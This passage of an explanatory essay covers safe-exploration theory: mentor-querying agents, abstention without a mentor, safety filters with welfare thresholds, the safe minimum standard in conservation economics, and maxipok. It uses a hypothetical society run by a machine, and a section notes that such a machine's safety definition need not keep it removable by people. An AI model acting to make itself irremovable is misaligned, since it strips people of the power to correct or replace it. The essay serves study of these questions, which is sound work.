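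The first result is that, without further assumptions, an agent that asks a mentor for help in a shrinking fraction of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if that mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, where knowing the safe action in one section reveals nothing about the others.

Suppose there are 10,000 sections with two possible actions in each, and the agent may ask 1,000 questions over a million rounds. It has to guess in at least 90 per cent of the sections, and about half of its guesses are wrong. In the construction, a wrong guess can carry an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000, but after about 450,000 wrong guesses, the agent's chance of having avoided catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

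Plaut, Zhu and Russell then prove that both the questions and the additional risk can become rare under these conditions:

- What the mentor does in one situation is almost as safe in similar situations.
- The mentor follows a rule from a class that the agent knows, and the class is simple enough to learn from examples when mistakes are harmless. For some classes, the situations must also be sufficiently varied, so that an adversary cannot keep choosing the hardest ones.
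- The agent can measure how similar a new situation is to those it has already asked about.

The agent learns the mentor's rule by asking occasional questions. Before acting, it looks for a similar situation in which the mentor took the action the agent is considering, and it asks for help if there is none. Learning the rule makes mistakes rare, and the similarity check limits how much risk each one adds. For example, 50 mistakes that each add at most 0.1 per cent to the risk add at most 5 per cent in total. The agent uses a stricter similarity check for longer periods, so that both the total added risk and the share of rounds in which it asks for help approach zero as the period grows.

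"Additional" here means compared with the mentor. If the mentor has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent's chance may be about the same. Plaut, Zhu and Russell say it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

Their agent only has to avoid catastrophe, and they left open whether an agent could also earn high rewards. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, prove that it can, under similar conditions. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that enters a trap gets no credit for doing its best inside it.

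Surprisingly, the same algorithm achieves both aims, whereas the idle society was perfectly safe and achieved almost nothing. The difference is that the idle machine avoided only one known kind of ruin, while Plaut and colleagues' agent is not told which outcomes are catastrophic. Its guarantee therefore has to cover every possibility that fits the assumptions, so the agent has to act much like the mentor in every respect that could matter. As a result, it earns nearly the same rewards as the mentor.

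*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an earlier agent that could surpass its adviser. The paper covers a finite number of possible environments, each with finitely many states. According to Plaut and colleagues, the agent approaches the best possible reward if the adviser always acts safely and has some chance of choosing the best action. But a society never returns to exactly the same state, so the newer method relies on similarity.

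Similarity becomes expensive when a situation has many features. In the 2025 theorem, the share of decisions that need a question falls roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of decisions and n is the number of features. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, this gives:

| Number of features | Share of questions after a million decisions | Decisions until the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
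| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

At one decision a day, a million decisions take about 2,700 years. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" when there are many features, and say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They expect that giving the agent records at the start could greatly reduce the number of questions it asks. The agent also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, and nobody has one.

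### Caution without a mentor

Each of these methods gets its information about danger from past disasters or from someone who already knows what is safe. Plaut and colleagues show why some such source is necessary with their "Heaven or Hell" problem. The agent must choose blindly, like the society choosing between two reforms, so avoiding hell is exactly as hard as finding heaven.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) examines how well an agent can do without a mentor if it can always abstain safely. Abstaining earns a reward of 0, while acting earns at most 1 but can do unlimited harm. The agent knows that acting is beneficial in one familiar situation and that rewards change only gradually as situations become less familiar. If rewards change by at most 2 per unit of distance, the agent loses at most 1 from a mistake half a unit away from the familiar situation. It can therefore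 experiment near that situation and stop acting where the results are bad.

If the situations the algorithm meets come from a fixed distribution, its average loss compared with the best choices shrinks to zero. But no algorithm can guarantee this if every situation is far from the familiar one. An algorithm that abstains doesn't learn what acting would have done, and trying an action even once could be catastrophic, so the only safe choice is to abstain every time.

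A government facing a new kind of banking crisis is in this position, except that abstaining may also ruin the society. Government officials could serve as mentors, but only if they know more about such a crisis than the machine has learned.

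## What a safe policy can give up

A society governed by a machine can fare badly even if the machine has learned to filter out destructive actions without error. The filter only limits what the machine may destroy and sets no minimum for what it has to achieve.

### A good future for a successor

A safe policy gives a society what one might call a handover property. After any step that passed the filter, a perfect successor who took over immediately could expect a long-run welfare of at least ω. (As before, this is an average over the possible next states, and the guarantee can fail with probability δ.)

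How much this is worth depends on whether and when a successor takes over. In the idle society, the machine delivers a welfare of 0.1 at every step, although 0.9 is possible. If a successor takes over after 50 years, the best attainable long-run welfare from that point is still 18. But measured from the start, the society's long-run welfare is only about 3.2, and it is 2 if nobody ever takes over.

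The definition doesn't ensure that anyone can take over from the machine, either. V*(s) compares only policies, which are rules for choosing among the actions delegated to the machine. A state in which nobody can remove the machine may therefore have the same V* as one in which parliament could remove it by a vote. The values differ only if citizens report lower utilities for living under a machine they can't remove.

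A filter can protect what people get if it evaluates each action by what the policy will do next. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models, which write text in small pieces called tokens. For each possible next token, a classifier predicts how likely the model's own continuation is to be safe, and the filter removes the token if this probability is below a threshold c. If the predictions are exact and some token always remains, the filtered model finishes safely with probability at least c from every point it reaches.

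A filter of this kind would stop the idle machine at ω = 10, since idling forever is worth only 2. But like the sustainability criterion of Barfuss and colleagues, it needs a forecast of the machine's later choices. Researchers can learn how a language model usually continues by running the same prompt thousands of times, but a society has only one history to observe.

### Who sets the threshold

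Berdoz and Wattenhofer allow any ω between the lowest and highest possible long-run welfare (0 to 20 in the running example) and give no rule for choosing it. Dividing ω by 20 gives the constant welfare it corresponds to. At ω = 10, a society that could have had a welfare of 0.9 forever may end up with 0.5 forever, and a single action can cause this and still satisfy the definition of safety.

A threshold of 18 would forbid that loss, but the filter would then need such an accurate world model that it would probably block everything. Even with a perfect model, a society whose V* is below 17.1 has no safe actions.

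One could instead set the threshold relative to the present, for example by forbidding any action that lowers V* by more than 0.5. This would suit rich and poor societies alike. But 16 permitted actions could lower V* from 18 to 10, so the rule would also need a fixed floor or a limit on the total decline.

For their own filter, Einbinder and colleagues calculate what a stricter threshold costs. If the unfiltered model answers a prompt safely with probability p, the filter interferes with at most a share

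c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p

of the responses that would have been safe anyway. With p = 0.9, this limit is about 3 per cent at c = 0.2, 11 per cent at c = 0.5 and 44 per cent at c = 0.8. Such a formula helps people choose a threshold, but it can't tell them how much interference to accept. For a society this is a political decision, and the machine's developer is a poor candidate to make it, since a low ω lets more of the machine's actions pass.

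### Late ruin and ruined minorities

Discounting weakens the protection further. Suppose a society has perfect welfare for some number of years, after which its welfare is certain to fall to zero forever, whatever anyone does. If the collapse is far enough away, the society's current state does not count as destructive. The table shows how many years of perfect welfare are enough.

| Threshold ω, as a share of the maximum | Good years needed if γ = 0.95 | Good years needed if γ = 0.99 |
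|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14 | 69 |
| 90% | 45 | 230 |
| 99% | 90 | 459 |

In *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics*, Bishop and Scott note that at a discount rate of 3 per cent, a dollar lost a century from now counts as five cents today. With γ = 0.95, the same dollar counts as 0.6 cents. The usual defence of discounting is that economic growth will make future people richer, so they can look after themselves. Bishop and Scott reply that output figures leave out environmental damage and that nobody knows how long growth will last. The defence is especially weak when the loss is ruin, because future people would then not be richer.

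They also draw on American trust law, which requires trustees to take more care with other people's property than with their own, and to preserve it before trying to increase it. If the living are trustees for later generations, they may discount their own future pleasures but should not risk what they hold for others. The viability kernel, which has no time horizon, fits this duty better than a discounted sum.

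If social welfare is an average, a policy can count as safe even when some people alive now are ruined. At ω = 10, half the population could have a utility of zero forever, as long as the other half had 1. At ω = 18, a tenth could. The product rule is stricter. If the lowest possible utility is 0.01, the share of people who could be left at that level is about 15 per cent at ω = 10 and 2 per cent at ω = 18. Only the rule based on the worst-off person's utility protects everyone, and Berdoz and Wattenhofer's theorems exclude it.

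Bishop and Scott make the same point about economic totals. An earthquake that devastates one region barely changes a global average, and AIDS has had little effect on the national output of rich countries, though those countries rightly treat it as a very serious problem.

A society could set a floor for each group, but it would have to check that a single policy can keep every group above its floor. Suppose there is only enough water to irrigate either the north or the south. Each region could reach a welfare of 18 if it got the water, but every policy ruins one of them. Jin and Egami's proposed cap on harm protects individuals more directly, but not from decisions that affect everyone at once.

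### The safe minimum standard

The economist S. V. Ciriacy-Wantrup faced a similar choice between avoiding ruin and maximising benefit in his work on natural resources. Some resources have what he called a "critical zone", where further loss may be irreversible, as when a species has too few members or too little habitat. His safe minimum standard requires society to keep resources out of this zone, while conventional economists would compare the costs and benefits of each case.

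Bishop (1977), in *The Economics of Endangered Species*, compares the two approaches using the California condor, a vulture with only about 50 birds left. Saving it meant leaving the oil under its main nesting area in the ground. Bishop estimated the lost benefits of development at about $3 million a year, perhaps 1 per cent of what Americans spent on chewing gum, and this was probably an overestimate.

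The main argument against the standard is that ignoring probabilities leads to absurd results. Ciriacy-Wantrup justified the standard with the game-theory principle of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Bishop points out that if losing the condor could cost at most $300 million, under this principle society would pay $299,999,999 to save it, however unlikely a loss that large was. The expected losses may also be small. Bishop and Scott discuss an estimate by the economists Simpson and Craft that losing a quarter of all species would reduce the value of future medicines by $111 billion, or about 0.01 per cent of projected world output.

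Supporters answer that nobody has the probabilities such calculations need. Before the discovery of penicillin, no one could have known that a fungus would matter to medicine. By 1977, scientists had tested only about 2 per cent of flowering plants for alkaloids, the group of compounds that includes morphine and quinine. Bishop and Scott use "nescience" for situations where people cannot even list the possible outcomes. They add that the $111 billion leaves out crops, energy and ecosystem services.

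This is a good reason to distrust the calculations, but it does not justify the game-theoretic argument. Ready and Bishop show in *Endangered species and the safe minimum standard* that two equally plausible games give opposite answers. Suppose saving a species costs 1 and an epidemic costs 100. If the species certainly contains a cure but the epidemic is uncertain, the worst possible loss is 1 if society saves the species and 100 if it doesn't, so society should save it. If the epidemic is certain but the cure is uncertain, the worst possible loss is 101 if society saves the species and 100 if it doesn't, so society should let it die out.

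The surviving version of the safe minimum standard is closer to a rule for buying insurance, in which society protects a species unless the cost is unacceptably high. Bishop (1978), in *Endangered Species and Uncertainty*, treats the acceptable cost as a question of how to divide burdens between generations. Economists can estimate the cost, but society has to decide whether it is acceptable. Berrens, Brookshire and colleagues (1998), in *Implementing the Safe Minimum Standard Approach*, studied endangered fish in the Colorado and Virgin rivers. They found the legal framework of the US Endangered Species Act consistent with the safe minimum standard, which makes an exception for "intolerable" costs.

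Under Berdoz and Wattenhofer's definition, an action that falls just short of ω is unsafe, however much people suffer without it. Bishop and Scott would probably treat the threshold as a "soft constraint", meant to show what people would have to give up for full protection. Similarly, a blocked action could go to a parliament, which would see what people lose because of the block and could overrule it after a thorough debate.

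### The value of keeping options open

Economists who prefer to maximise benefits also reply that they can put a price on irreversibility. The idea goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974).

A hypothetical society can dam a valley now for a benefit of 10. The valley's wildlife has a 30 per cent chance of being worth 30 and is otherwise worth nothing, so its expected value is 9. If the society had to make a final decision now, it would build the dam. But it can also wait a few years and learn what the wildlife is worth, though the delay reduces the dam's value to 9. It would then keep the valley if the wildlife is valuable and build the dam if not, which is worth 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 9 = 15.3 on average. Waiting without learning anything would be worth only 9, so the chance to learn is worth 6.3.

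The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. This value doesn't depend on risk aversion. V* already includes it if the state of the world model includes what the society knows, because the best policy waits whenever waiting is better. A near-optimal policy would therefore protect options without a separate safety rule.

Relying on this has two problems. First, the calculation needs the figures of 30 and 30 per cent, which people in a state of nescience lack. In 1977, Bishop knew of no method for estimating quasi-option value in practice. Second, Berdoz and Wattenhofer assume that preferences never change, which removes one of the main reasons for keeping options open. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) derives a value of this type from uncertainty about what people will want in future. According to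 the paper, this uncertainty has the same effect, under certain conditions, as a lower discount rate on future benefits.

### Acceptable futures and the best ones

In ethics, the same dispute concerns the whole future of humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed, as a rule of thumb, that people acting for the common good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of the potential for a good future. Bostrom's rule, called maxipok, depends on what remains possible, as Berdoz and Wattenhofer's threshold does.

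William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against Maxipok in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought. In their main example, terrorists with biological weapons pose a 1 per cent risk of extinction. A world government would remove the risk, but it would permanently increase authoritarian control and make the future 5 per cent less valuable. If a good future is worth 1, the status quo is worth 0.99 and the world government 0.95. The world government is still the better choice under Maxipok, which counts the 0.01 gained from survival but not the 0.05 lost in quality.

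If a good future has a long-run welfare of 18, the two options are worth 17.8 and 17.1. Both meet the safety condition at ω = 10, so a safe policy allows the society to choose the worse option but doesn't push it to do so.

The best defence of maxipok is that almost all possible futures are either nearly worthless or extremely good. Bostrom suggests that many good-enough civilisations would gradually approach the best possible course. If so, the value of the future depends almost entirely on surviving in good enough shape, and smaller improvements hardly matter.

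MacAskill and Assadi doubt this. A dictator with permanent power could learn what is good and not care, or could avoid finding out. Different groups might also divide the resources, with some using them well and others badly, which would make every level of value in between possible. They answer the objection that smaller improvements fade over time by arguing that values, institutions and the distribution of power could become fixed this century, particularly if people hand control to advanced AI. They still think preventing extinction is important.

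The dispute affects how carefully a society needs to choose ω. If V* were always either below 1 or above 18, thresholds of 2 and 17 would identify the same states as destructive, though the lower threshold would allow far riskier gambles. If every value in between is possible, each choice of ω gives up some futures that people would have good reason to want. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that major international laws should need periodic reauthorisation. A similar rule for a governing machine would give a successor a better chance of replacing it.

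### Maximising welfare within a safety limit

A natural way to combine the two standards is to choose the action with the highest expected welfare among those that pass the safety test. Ciriacy-Wantrup already described his standard as a constraint within which economists could optimise. In the idle society, working and idling both pass at ω = 10, so a machine that maximises welfare chooses working, and the society gets 18 instead of 2.

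The combination also tolerates mistakes better than near-optimality alone. If the machine misjudges which permitted action is best, the society loses some welfare, but the filter still blocks the destructive actions. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) proves a similar result for machine controllers that use a learned estimate of future costs to choose among permitted actions. The system stays in its safe set however inaccurate that estimate is.

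With Berdoz and Wattenhofer's filter, however, the combination adds very little. The filter applies the same threshold to every action in a state, so if a machine maximises the estimate that the filter uses, its highest-scoring action passes whenever any action does. The filter can stop such a machine but can't change which action it chooses, so it would not prevent the boom in the boom society.

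The safety test therefore has to measure something that the welfare ranking doesn't. A filter based on the viability kernel would leave the boom society only the steady life, and the society would lose less than half a per cent of its welfare. The loss can be much larger. In the tipping model of Barfuss and colleagues, with a 10 per cent risk of collapse and a 20 per cent chance of recovery, a society that never risks collapse gets a welfare of 10 instead of about 12.9.

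*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows when a safety filter reduces performance no more than safety itself requires. A perfect filter leaves an action alone if every possible result lies in the viability kernel, and otherwise replaces it with an action that meets this condition. The filter leaves safe policies unchanged and makes every other policy safe, so the best result attainable with it is exactly that of the best safe policy. A learning algorithm that would find the optimum in an ordinary environment also finds this one, without ever leaving the kernel.

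Approximate filters were tested on a simulated car that had to reach a goal or drive around a circle without hitting anything. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by an emergency manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could still come to a stop. With this filter, the car had no safety violations in five training runs on each task and performed as well as or better than cars trained with standard methods. Another filter, which relied on a learned estimate of safety, allowed some violations.

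These results hold only if the program learns with the filter in place. Adding a filter to a finished policy is less reliable, because the policy may keep proposing actions that the filter rejects. *FAITH* (2026), a paper on filters for complex robots, notes that replacing each rejected action with the nearest safe one does not maximise performance.

*Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) gives an upper bound on the loss that grows with 1/(1 − γ)². In the running example, suppose no single choice is worth more than 1 above or below the policy's average. A filter that removes actions and rescales the probabilities of the rest can then guarantee a total loss of at most 2 only if it removes no more than about 0.0014 per cent of the policy's probability in any state.

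A filter that is too strict can also remove the best safe policy. One way to guard against this is to limit how often the filter blocks an action needlessly. The filter in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) tries random plans for what to do after an action and blocks the action if none of them is safe. If 800 plans all fail, one can be 95 per cent confident that at most 1 per cent of the plans it could have drawn are safe. But a society may have only one way out of a crisis. If it takes ten correct yes-or-no decisions, 800 random plans will all miss it about 46 per cent of the time.

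A government could not meet the conditions of Oh and colleagues' theorem. The theorem requires the probability of failure to be exactly zero, and by that standard the kernel of a real society is probably empty. The theorem does not cover filters that permit small risks. The simulated car also practiced for 100,000 to 150,000 steps, which would take a government making one decision a day at least 270 years.
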